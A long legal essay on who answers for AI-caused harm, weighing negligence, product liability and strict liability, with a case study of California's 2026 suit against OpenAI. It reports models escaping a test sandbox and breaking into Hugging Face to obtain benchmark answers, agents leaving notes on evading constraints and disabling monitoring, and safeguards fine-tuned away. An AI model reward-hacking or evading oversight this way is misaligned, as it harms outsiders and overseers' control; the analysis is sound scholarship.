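# Who should answer for harm done by an AI model: responsibility and control in hosted services, third-party apps and open weights

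## Three ways to deploy a model, and the legal ideas used to assign responsibility

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer, a picture or a piece of software. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a company sets by training the model on huge amounts of data. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, but everyone else needs a holder of the weights to run it for them.

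An AI model can contribute to harm by, for example, encouraging a user's suicide or writing convincing lies for a fraudster. The company that trained the model, a business that built an app on it, someone who altered it, and the person who typed the request may all have contributed too. American courts mostly decide who pays under tort law, which lets an injured person sue for compensation. Its rules are largely made by judges and differ from state to state. Most predate AI by decades, and much depends on what a defendant could have expected and could have done about it.

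### From developer to user

The developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides how to release it. A modifier changes the model afterwards, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. A deployer uses the model in a product or service for others, and users send it requests. One company may have several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. Other participants include websites such as Hugging Face, which store weights for anyone to download, and suppliers of data and computing power, which *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) includes in its longer list. The person harmed, such as the victim of the fraud, may never have used the system.

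The vocabulary is not settled. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" only for a firm that adapts a model to a particular use, while the EU's AI Act applies the word to an organisation that uses an AI system and calls the developer a "provider".

Each party in this chain knows less about the parts further from it. As Reed and colleagues describe it, developers know their models' limits and typical failures but not what people will do with them. Deployers fit the model to the setting where harm happens, but they are often smaller and less technically able. Users know their own purposes best but may know nothing about flaws that arose earlier in the chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon", from Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues, to describe how a firm sees little of the chain beyond the companies it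 has contracts with.

### What the developer can still do after release

Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning they run on servers belonging to the developer or its contractor. People reach them through a website or an app. Another company can build on the same model through an API, which lets its software send requests to those servers and receive answers. That company usually writes a system prompt, or standing instructions, and may fine-tune its own version of the model. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the developer keeps control over all of this and can revoke access to both the original and the fine-tuned version. With open weights, the developer posts the numbers that make up the model online, and anyone can download, copy, run and alter them.

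| Power | Developer's own hosted service | Another company's app, on a hosted model | Open weights run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| See use | Developer | Developer sees the requests that reach its servers; the app company sees its own users' activity | Only whoever runs the copy |
| Identify users | Developer, if it checks age or identity | App company; the developer may know only the app company | Nobody upstream |
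| Change behaviour | Developer | Developer, through the model and its filters; app company, through instructions and fine-tuning | Anyone with a copy |
| Cut off a customer | Developer | Developer can cut off the app; app company can cut off a user | Nobody |
| Recall the model | Developer | Developer, including versions fine-tuned through its API | Nobody; a download site can only stop further downloads |

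*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, one hosted and one released with open weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written. OpenAI could stop offering the model, but existing copies would still work.

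People can also change what OpenAI built into those copies. A developer can release filters with open weights, but anyone running the model can easily turn them off. Safeguards trained into the weights are harder to remove, but fine-tuning can undo them too. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also point out that the same freedom lets outside researchers study near-frontier models and keeps control of the technology from concentrating in a few companies.

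A company may hold a power listed in the table without using it well. Customers can also fine-tune safeguards away through an API, and Ramakrishnan points out that the developer can step in only if it notices, which takes monitoring that not every organisation can manage. In a common mixed case, an app company downloads open weights and runs them on its own servers, where it can watch its users, ban them and change the model at will. The original developer can do none of this. The amount of control in the chain as a whole may then be much the same as in a hosted service, but the app company holds it instead of the developer.

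### Negligence, step by step

According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. A torts textbook on Open Casebook divides a negligence claim into five parts: duty, breach, cause, proximate cause and harm. The person suing must prove each one on the balance of probabilities.

The first question is whether the defendant owed a duty, and in most cases nobody disputes that it did. Everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) stress in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that this duty does not depend on a contract, so a developer can owe it to a stranger who has never agreed to any terms of service. The important exception, which Choi (2024) describes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*,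 is that nobody usually has to stop a third party from doing harm unless there is a special relationship, such as custody, or the defendant actively increased the danger. Much of the argument about misused models therefore starts with whether the developer merely failed to stop a wrongdoer or created the risk.

Breach means falling short of reasonable care, judged by an objective standard. Choi explains that a hobbyist who trains models would have to know whatever a reasonably prudent modeller knows, and that following industry custom is no defence if the whole industry is careless. But a developer need not have adopted research so new that few people use it. In practice, a jury weighs how likely and how grave the danger was against the usefulness of the conduct. Evidence can be hard to get because the developer holds it. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts start letting juries find a breach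 from a model's behaviour alone when it plainly malfunctions, for example by urging a child towards suicide.

The plaintiff must next show factual cause, meaning that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. This is easy when a fully self-driving car hits a barrier. It gets harder if the developer can argue that the missing safeguard would have made no difference. It may be hardest when nobody can trace the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a victim's bank login, and a victim who never learns that AI was involved. Such cases are more likely when the weights are run locally, since no central log exists.

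Scope of liability, which older cases call proximate cause, limits which consequences of a careless act someone is liable for. The American Law Institute's third *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the law that courts may choose to follow, limits liability to harms arising from the risks that made the conduct careless; the defence lawyers' magazine For The Defense (2010) reprints the rule. Under this rule, a company that carelessly releases a model that is good at writing malicious code could be liable for an attack using such code, but not for a customer's fall over a cable while downloading the model, even though the release was a factual cause of the fall.

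Finally, the law must recognise the kind of damage done. Bodily injury and property damage count, but purely financial loss and emotional distress on its own often do not, which matters a lot for systems that mostly produce words. Ramakrishnan gives the examples of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer and a chatbot that draws a child into sexualised conversation and causes severe distress. Even if the developer was negligent, traditional doctrine may give neither victim a claim, because the duty of care covers such losses only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should widen the duty where a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

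### When someone else does the harm

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. Courts differ on when to consider foreseeability. The third *Restatement* treats it as a factor in breach, not duty, whereas California still treats it as a main consideration in deciding whether a duty exists (Steenson, 2023). This matters because judges decide duty and can end a case early on that ground, while breach normally goes to the jury.

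A radio contest shows how the idea works when a third party causes the injury. In July 1970 the Los Angeles station KHJ sent a disc jockey around the area in a red car, announced his movements on air and offered cash to the first listener who found him and met a condition. Two teenagers who had reached one stop too late chased him towards the next at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced another car off the road, killing the driver. A jury found against the station, and the Supreme Court of California unanimously upheld the verdict in *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975). The station had pointed out that nobody had been hurt in the contest before, but the court answered that this reasoning would prevent the first victim of any danger from recovering damages. The teenagers' recklessness did not excuse the station either, because reckless driving by excited young listeners was the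 hazard the contest had created.

A defendant in the station's position will often plead superseding cause, meaning a later act by someone else that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. The standard California jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), puts the burden on the defendant, who has to prove four things:

- the other person's misconduct came after the defendant's own conduct;
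- a reasonable person would see it as a highly unusual response to the situation;
- the defendant neither knew nor had reason to expect that the other person would act wrongfully;
- the resulting harm was of a different kind from what the defendant's conduct could have led one to expect.

The council has a separate instruction for deliberate wrongs and crimes, *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025). Under it, a defendant escapes liability by proving that it could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to exploit the situation to commit this type of act. Courts once treated a later crime as breaking the chain of causation almost automatically, but they no longer do. Under New Jersey Courts' *Charge 6.14*, reasonably foreseeable acts of third persons likewise do not excuse a negligent defendant, so the basic rule is not unique to California.

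Applied to AI, these rules seem at first to favour the injured person. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that experts keep warning of serious misuse and that the leading companies themselves acknowledge the possibility, which makes it awkward for those companies to call such misuse unforeseeable. Similarly, if thousands of people have already stripped the safeguards from open models, this is evidence that a developer has lost control of the weights, but the developer will also struggle to show that it had no reason to expect the next person to do the same.

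But a general expectation of misuse may not be enough, because one of the California rulings that the Judicial Council quotes requires a "particular and foreseeable hazard" to a member of a foreseeable class of victims. KHJ was also urging its listeners, live, towards a known stretch of road, and a developer that publishes weights does nothing comparable. Choi thinks a developer has a weak argument that harm was unforeseeable when users merely trick a model with malicious prompts, but a stronger one when third parties have retrained it until it behaves quite differently. Wang and colleagues add that the makers of general-purpose tools with many lawful uses, such as telephones, are not usually liable for the crimes people plan with them. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers even where the misuse was foreseeable, partly because they thought liability was socially undesirable. Foreseeability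 therefore does not always decide the case, and judges in different states may well reach different decisions about the same model.

Foreseeability also does little to divide responsibility among several careless parties. The verdict in *Weirum* was against both the station and one of the drivers. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that foreseeing harm in general may establish that a developer owes some duty but does not determine how to divide the fault between the developer and the others in the chain.

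### Defective products, and whether software is one

Product liability gives an injured person another way to sue. The claim concerns the condition of the product and not, at least officially, the conduct of its makers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), a plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant sold the product commercially, that its manufacture, design or warnings were defective, and that the defect caused the injury.

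A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's plan, like one kettle in ten thousand with a badly fixed handle. AI models are least likely to have this kind of defect, because every copy of the weights is normally the same. A design defect affects the whole line, as when every kettle has a handle that gets too hot. A chatbot for the general public with no means of keeping children out of adult conversations might be an example. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger, or about how to avoid it, when reasonable instructions would have made the product safer.

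Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, usually by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at acceptable cost. The choice of test could matter for chatbots. Most people firmly expect that a homework helper will not encourage self-harm, and a jury can apply that expectation without knowing anything about machine learning. Under the risk-utility test, the two sides end up in a technical dispute about which filters or training methods were available, and the case looks much like a negligence case. Choi argues that most of product liability, despite its reputation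 for strictness, has drifted back to a standard of reasonableness.

Third-party crime is also treated differently in design-defect claims. In *Collins v. Navistar* (2013), which the Judicial Council cites, someone threw a piece of concrete at a truck's windshield and killed the driver. A California appeal court held that the jury instruction on third-party crime did not fit the claim of defective windshield design, since a flaw in the glass was not why the attacker threw the concrete. By analogy, a developer facing a design-defect claim might not be able to rely on the criminal's act as it could against a negligence claim, though no court has to apply this reasoning to software.

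All of this applies only if the software counts as a product. The usual American definition covers tangible personal property, and Berbari and Laws, in an article on the law firm Maslon's website, collect rulings that kept software outside it: a Kentucky federal court on video games in 2000 and a New York one on Amazon's website in 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service, judges reasoned either that the software was a service or that the complaint was about ideas and expression, for which liability would raise free-speech problems. In some newer rulings, courts look at the particular function that caused the harm and treat software as a product if the developer designed it, marketed it to the masses and controlled the feature at fault. One federal court has reasoned this way about a chatbot app. Ramakrishnan still considers the question open because no state court has clearly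 resolved it.

The classification affects who can be liable, as well as the burden of proving fault. Wang and colleagues note that every business in the chain of sale can be liable for a defective product, and that the court lets them settle among themselves who finally pays. Special rules for component suppliers reduce this liability, but they assume that the component can be distinguished from the finished product, which is often impossible after fine-tuning. The altered model can't be separated into the developer's share and the modifier's share, so a court would have to reconstruct what each change did, which would be slow and very expensive.

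Product liability is also hard to apply because it conventionally looks for a defect that existed when the product left the manufacturer, as *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out. A hosted model stays with its developer, who may alter it every few weeks, which is one of Choi's reasons for doubting that it is a product at all. Open weights are more like an ordinary manufactured product than hosted models are, because they leave the developer at a definite moment and in a definite state. But developers often give them away, and Ramakrishnan doubts that product liability reaches the many open releases that involve no commercial sale or distribution. If it doesn't, claims over these models, which nobody can recall, would have to rely mainly on negligence.

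Two other legal ideas, strict liability and immunity, come up repeatedly. Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Outside product cases, American courts confine it to a few activities, such as storing explosives. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts rarely extend it to the maker of a dangerous object once the object has left the maker's possession. An immunity blocks a claim that might otherwise succeed. The most relevant one for online services is Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that protects them from liability as publishers of other people's content.

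### What should a duty follow?

None of these doctrines settles who in the chain should owe a duty of care. The duty could depend on retained control, meaning what a company can still see, change or stop when the harm occurs. It could also depend on the power to have prevented the harm earlier, or on something else.

Retained control is an appealing basis for responsibility because it puts the duty on someone who can act on it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI system as a stack of layers and would hold whoever controls a layer liable when that layer fails. Naming a customer as the system's owner on paper would not make that customer responsible for layers it cannot control. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* reaches a compatible result for apps built on an API, where a downstream company that removes safeguards would take on more of the liability and the model developer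 would carry less.

Open weights are the hard case for this approach. If duties last only as long as control does, a developer has almost none after publishing its weights, even though it held every power in the table before then. A company could shed responsibility by choosing the one form of release that it can never take back. Choi has a related worry that treating models as finished products emboldens developers to release them to the public and disclaim responsibility for what follows. Wang and colleagues have doubts about foreseeability, but they do not think upstream companies should be exempt either.

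A duty based on earlier power to prevent harm would cover the decision to release a model and the testing and training before it. That would close the loophole, but it would require developers to foresee a great deal. Ramakrishnan concedes that the most effective ways to draw out a model's dangerous abilities may become clear only after release, when it is too late to reconsider. And the more people who act between the release and the harm, the more a developer would be answering for choices that others made freely and perhaps criminally.

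Some approaches combine these ideas. Reed and colleagues, writing about regulation more than lawsuits, would allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm, while leaving the regulated business that uses the AI primarily responsible. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports a looser rule in Colorado, where a 2026 law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault when automated decisions lead to discrimination claims. A court then doesn't have to hold only one party responsible, but it still has to decide what a developer without any remaining control did wrong, and how much weight to give that compared with the conduct of the company running the system.

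## When the developer controls everything: California's suit over the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the company whose website stores open weights. OpenAI had trained the models, set up the test, turned off some of the safeguards and run everything on its own machines. No customer, app company or modifier was involved. OpenAI would therefore have a duty whether that duty is based on retained control or on earlier power to prevent harm. The argument is about fault, meaning whether OpenAI has to pay only if it was careless, and what would count as careless.

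### What the two companies disclosed

Hugging Face was the first to report the intrusion publicly, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed it to a system of autonomous AI agents. An agent uses a model to work through a long task, choosing its own steps and operating other software without a person approving each action. These agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but it was still checking whether the agents had accessed customers' or partners' data.

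Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents had been running on its models GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one that it had not released. It had been testing their hacking ability on a benchmark, a standard set of problems, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. To estimate the most the models could do, OpenAI also left out the classifiers, automatic filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking. The test was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only network access was to an internal service for installing software.

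According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and worked their way through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. OpenAI says they then worked out that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the hacking test, and broke in to get them, partly with stolen credentials. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the models' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

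Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI had already investigated internally when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. California says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The difference matters for a negligence claim because in the first account OpenAI's own staff had at least noticed that something was wrong. In both accounts, Hugging Face was dealing with the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible.

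### California's complaint

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation in a statement included in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But on 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, citing press reports of earlier warnings: one agent had apparently left notes for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop such tests until it could show that it could run them responsibly. Three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena demanding information.

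California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, in *People v. OpenAI Foundation*. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the picture of a rogue AI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

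The state also alleges a pattern of agents running on OpenAI's models attacking or entering code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. A swarm of them allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is alarming, but it shouldn't be read as a count of intrusions, because a loss of control need not involve an attack on an outsider.

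Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that about 1,200 agents took part in a shared message board. Some 700 of them allegedly went on to attack Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days. The state also says that OpenAI had not set up the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October.

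Neither of the state's two claims is for negligence. One is for public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. The classic examples are fouled rivers and blocked roads, but courts have applied the idea more widely. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Nuisance suits the state because it can ask a judge to order a danger removed without proving how much harm it did to any particular person. The claim is harder to make here than in the lead paint case, where the paint was already on people's walls. California will have to show that OpenAI's internal testing interferes with the public now, although the best-documented attack hit one company and, on that company's first account, did limited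 damage.

The second claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices as well as misleading advertising. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. This claim could succeed even if the attack was nobody's fault, since it would depend on whether OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people. But it would be a poor general rule for AI harms, because a developer that promised nothing about safety would have made no such statements to sue over.

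The state wants an injunction, abatement of the alleged nuisance, disgorgement (giving up profits) and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control, or $44 million if it counted 17,600 hostile actions. Counting every customer who saw a misleading promise could make the penalty far larger. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models may well matter more than the penalties.

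OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, to stronger safeguards, and to a new framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals.

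The first part of that reply is partly true. Earlier in November, four non-profit groups sued five developers under the same law, asking only for an injunction. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents involving Anthropic's models too, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. But pointing to a shared problem is a weak defence if the whole industry is being careless. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

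The case is very new. Bonta was still introducing it to his newsletter readers on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after being served. The allegations are untested, and because of the claims the state chose, a court may never have to answer the more interesting legal questions.

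### Can a model's unexpected act break the chain of causation?

If Hugging Face had sued for negligence, OpenAI could have tried to argue that the models' actions, which it described as unintended, were a superseding cause. It had told the models to attack targets inside a test, and they attacked a real company, which nobody had asked them to do.

The usual form of the defence fits badly because the California jury instructions refer to another person's misconduct, and the law does not treat a model as a person. A model breaking out of its developer's servers is closer to an equipment failure than to a crime by an outsider. Courts sometimes find that an extraordinary natural event, such as a freak flood, breaks the chain of causation, and a developer might argue that a wholly new kind of model behaviour is similar.

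That argument would depend on how precisely OpenAI had to foresee what happened. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it comes about, so an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. It cites *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Workers had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The defendant was liable because burns from an unattended lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

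On this reasoning, OpenAI did not need to predict the route the models would take or that they would choose Hugging Face. It was asking models with some of their safeguards off to break into computer systems. Unauthorised access to someone else's systems was the obvious risk, and presumably a large part of why the test ran in a sandbox. OpenAI could not easily call the sandbox a serious precaution while claiming that no reasonable developer would have thought of an escape.

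*Acting with AI* is more doubtful about foreseeability in general. It argues that if nobody can foresee the particular steps by which an agent does harm, proximate cause becomes a fiction that courts apply in hindsight. This worry has some merit. If "the model might escape and damage something" is specific enough, developers will almost never escape liability by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, and any real limit on liability will have to come from whether the developer breached its duty of care. The worry seems less pressing on the facts of July 2026, because the harm so closely resembled the task in the test.

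Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or the comparative fault of others. OpenAI could not escape a damages claim by arguing that the models acted by themselves, but it could still argue that its sandbox met a reasonable standard and that an unknown flaw defeated it. AB 316 doesn't impose strict liability, so the plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case.

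*Acting with AI* points out that the law also doesn't settle how to divide fault among several companies. That hardly matters for the Hugging Face attack, but it could matter even for other tests of unreleased models. OpenAI has described an incident at Irregular, an outside company that tests its models for cybersecurity risks. Irregular meant to keep its test offline, but a set-up mistake let the models reach the public internet. If the models had damaged someone's systems, AB 316 would have stopped the two companies from blaming the models, but not from blaming each other.

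### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for developers' liability, while most legal scholars writing on the subject prefer other rules. One reason is its flexibility. The most powerful models do a huge range of things and their abilities change quickly, so a general standard of reasonable care suits them better than rules written for a particular kind of product. In the July incident, for example, product liability would probably be useless to Hugging Face, because OpenAI had never sold the research model responsible for much of the attack, and Ramakrishnan lists internal use among the situations that product liability does not cover well. Negligence does not have this gap, because a company can be careless with something it has never sold.

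The other reason is that testing benefits people other than the developer. Testing how well an unreleased model can hack produces information useful to governments, network defenders and rival labs, most of whom pay nothing for it. A jury deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable care can consider that value. If the law instead held OpenAI liable for all the harm its tests caused, OpenAI might run too few tests, because it would keep only part of the benefit.

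But this argument can excuse too much. OpenAI was also developing models that it hoped to sell, and the value of the test doesn't explain why nobody stopped the agents sooner. OpenAI could have run the test differently.

The unknown flaw in the installation service is weak evidence of carelessness, since even a careful company cannot repair a fault that nobody has found. The state has a stronger argument about monitoring. If agents really spent two and a half days attacking an outside company, an alarm for unexpected internet traffic seems a small precaution compared with the danger. The earlier warnings would be the best evidence, if the state can prove them, because a developer that knows its agents have already escaped has much less excuse for running the next test in the same way. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would also help the state. Breaking an internal policy is not automatically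 negligence, but a jury can treat the policy as evidence of what the company itself thought necessary.

OpenAI holds most of this evidence. Bonta complains that it answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages describing some of the incidents. An attorney general has more power to obtain documents than most plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan's behavioural malfunction rule is meant for this situation. When a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or plainly falls short of legitimate expectations of safe performance, the plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence of breach. The developer could then show what care it had taken, and the jury could still find in its favour.

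Breaking into a company's servers with stolen credentials is about as close to a crime as a model's behaviour can get. But OpenAI had told the models to hack, so it could say that they were doing what the test required, only in the wrong place. That might be a good answer to a customer complaining that the model did not work, but it is a poor one to Hugging Face, which had every right to expect another company's experiment to stay on that company's computers.

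Courts might not need a new rule. Under an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from an accident that does not normally happen without it, provided that the defendant controlled whatever caused the injury. The standard example is a barrel of flour that falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Control is usually hard to show with AI because many companies may have worked on the system, but it is easy to show here because the developer controlled everything. It is harder to show that agents normally escape only when someone has been careless, because nobody has enough experience with them to know.

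Ramakrishnan's proposal to widen the duty of care may matter even more to a victim like Hugging Face. Its likely losses are the costs of investigating the attack, replacing credentials and reassuring customers. These are purely financial, so under the traditional rule Hugging Face might recover very little even if it proved that OpenAI was careless.

### Weil's case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, an article due to appear in the Oregon Law Review. He objects that negligence law makes the plaintiff identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a developer might take every known precaution, still impose a serious risk on everyone else, and owe nothing for the harm that results. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm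 regardless of the precautions it took. It would then have a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of, and to consider whether the activity is worth the risk.

Strict liability is also easier to argue here than in most AI cases. The models were on OpenAI's own servers, so the usual objection that the dangerous thing has left its maker's possession does not apply. The closest precedent may be the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not personally been careless, but he was liable because he kept something on the land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. A model that can break into computers, running in a sandbox, fits this description fairly well.

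Modern American law is narrower. The third *Restatement of Torts* reserves this kind of strict liability for activities that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care. Copied data and stolen credentials are not physical harm, so Hugging Face would need a court to extend the rule. In 1994, Australia's highest court absorbed the *Rylands* rule into negligence in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones*. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites that case for the principle that the care required rises with the danger. This approach may be a reasonable compromise for tests like OpenAI's, because a very demanding standard of care gives plaintiffs much of the benefit of strict liability.

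How much the choice between negligence and strict liability matters depends on which account of the facts is right. If OpenAI ignored signs of earlier escapes and failed to follow its own monitoring policy, it is at fault under a negligence standard, and strict liability mainly saves the plaintiff the expense of proving that fault. If OpenAI built a sound sandbox and monitored it sensibly, but the sandbox failed because of a flaw nobody knew about, only strict liability would make OpenAI pay. Even then, it is hard to see why Hugging Face should bear the loss, since it gained nothing special from the test and had no part in deciding to run it.

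Weil's second proposal is for courts to add punitive damages in smaller cases that arise from dangers that could also cause a catastrophe, so that developers pay for the catastrophic risk while they still can. A company that causes a catastrophe can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of ordinary damages does too little to discourage the risk. The non-profits make a similar point in their complaint, citing Anthropic's warning in its stock market listing filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

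Suppose, using invented numbers, that the July attack cost Hugging Face $5 million, and that one in every thousand such escapes would cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The average cost of disaster is then $1 billion per escape, and a court following Weil's logic would add roughly that amount to the $5 million. A developer of this size would barely notice having to pay $5 million, but it would notice an extra $1 billion.

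Nobody knows whether one in a thousand is the right figure, and changing it to one in a million would cut the award from $1 billion to $1 million. American courts would also resist an award of $1 billion. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages much more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and this award would be 200 times the compensation. California law also requires proof of malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages. Conscious disregard of other people's safety can count as malice, so Bonta's version of events might already support punitive damages. Weil's proposal would make the difference if OpenAI had only been careless or unlucky.

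### Whether liability makes developers look away

Ramakrishnan's most serious worry about liability, which also applies to negligence, is that the prospect of being sued can discourage developers from investigating the risks of their models and from telling anyone what they find. That is particularly bad in AI, because society depends heavily on developers to discover those risks.

The California suit's figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI itself. According to Boone, Bonta also uses OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A company lawyer reading the complaint might well conclude that OpenAI should have published less. The letter from the 15 attorneys general went further by asking OpenAI to stop the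 tests that measure how dangerous its models are.

Still, OpenAI could not have hidden the July attack by staying silent, because Hugging Face detected it and made it public on its own. Bonta accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, including by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Fear of liability may explain some of that reluctance, but less liability would not necessarily have made OpenAI more candid.

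Strict liability changes these incentives without clearly improving them. Under negligence, an internal warning can make a developer liable for an accident it would not otherwise have to answer for, so it has some reason not to look for problems. Under strict liability, it pays whether or not it knew, so it has more reason to find problems before they become expensive. But it would still want to avoid creating evidence that its model had caused a particular injury. Weil's punitive damages could be worse in this respect, because the developer's own estimate of catastrophic risk would be some of the best evidence for a huge award. Regulators would probably want that estimate to be honest more than any other document the developer writes.

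Ramakrishnan concludes that no adjustment to tort law will solve this, and calls for regulation before harm occurs. *Acting with AI* mentions that California's SB 53 already requires leading developers to have safety frameworks and to report critical incidents. Such a law limits a company's choice about what to disclose, but a company cannot report a danger it never looked for. Ramakrishnan would therefore give government bodies or credibly neutral outside experts the power to check that developers are investigating properly.

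## A hosted chatbot and its users: the ChatGPT lawsuits

The Hugging Face intrusion involved no customer. In the ChatGPT lawsuits, OpenAI again ran the model on its own servers, but outside users were prompting it. Some of these users killed themselves, and others attacked or threatened people who may never have used the service. OpenAI can therefore point to a human decision between its product and the harm. The plaintiffs usually reply that OpenAI could see that decision developing.

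### What OpenAI can see and do during a conversation

Every message to ChatGPT goes to OpenAI's servers, where classifiers can score it for signs of danger. Since 2024 a memory feature, on by default, has let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, according to the Florida Attorney General's complaint in *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global* (2026). OpenAI learns far more about how each customer uses ChatGPT than a carmaker learns about how each customer drives. OpenAI can make the model refuse, show the user a crisis line, end the conversation, pass it to a human reviewer, close the account or call the police.

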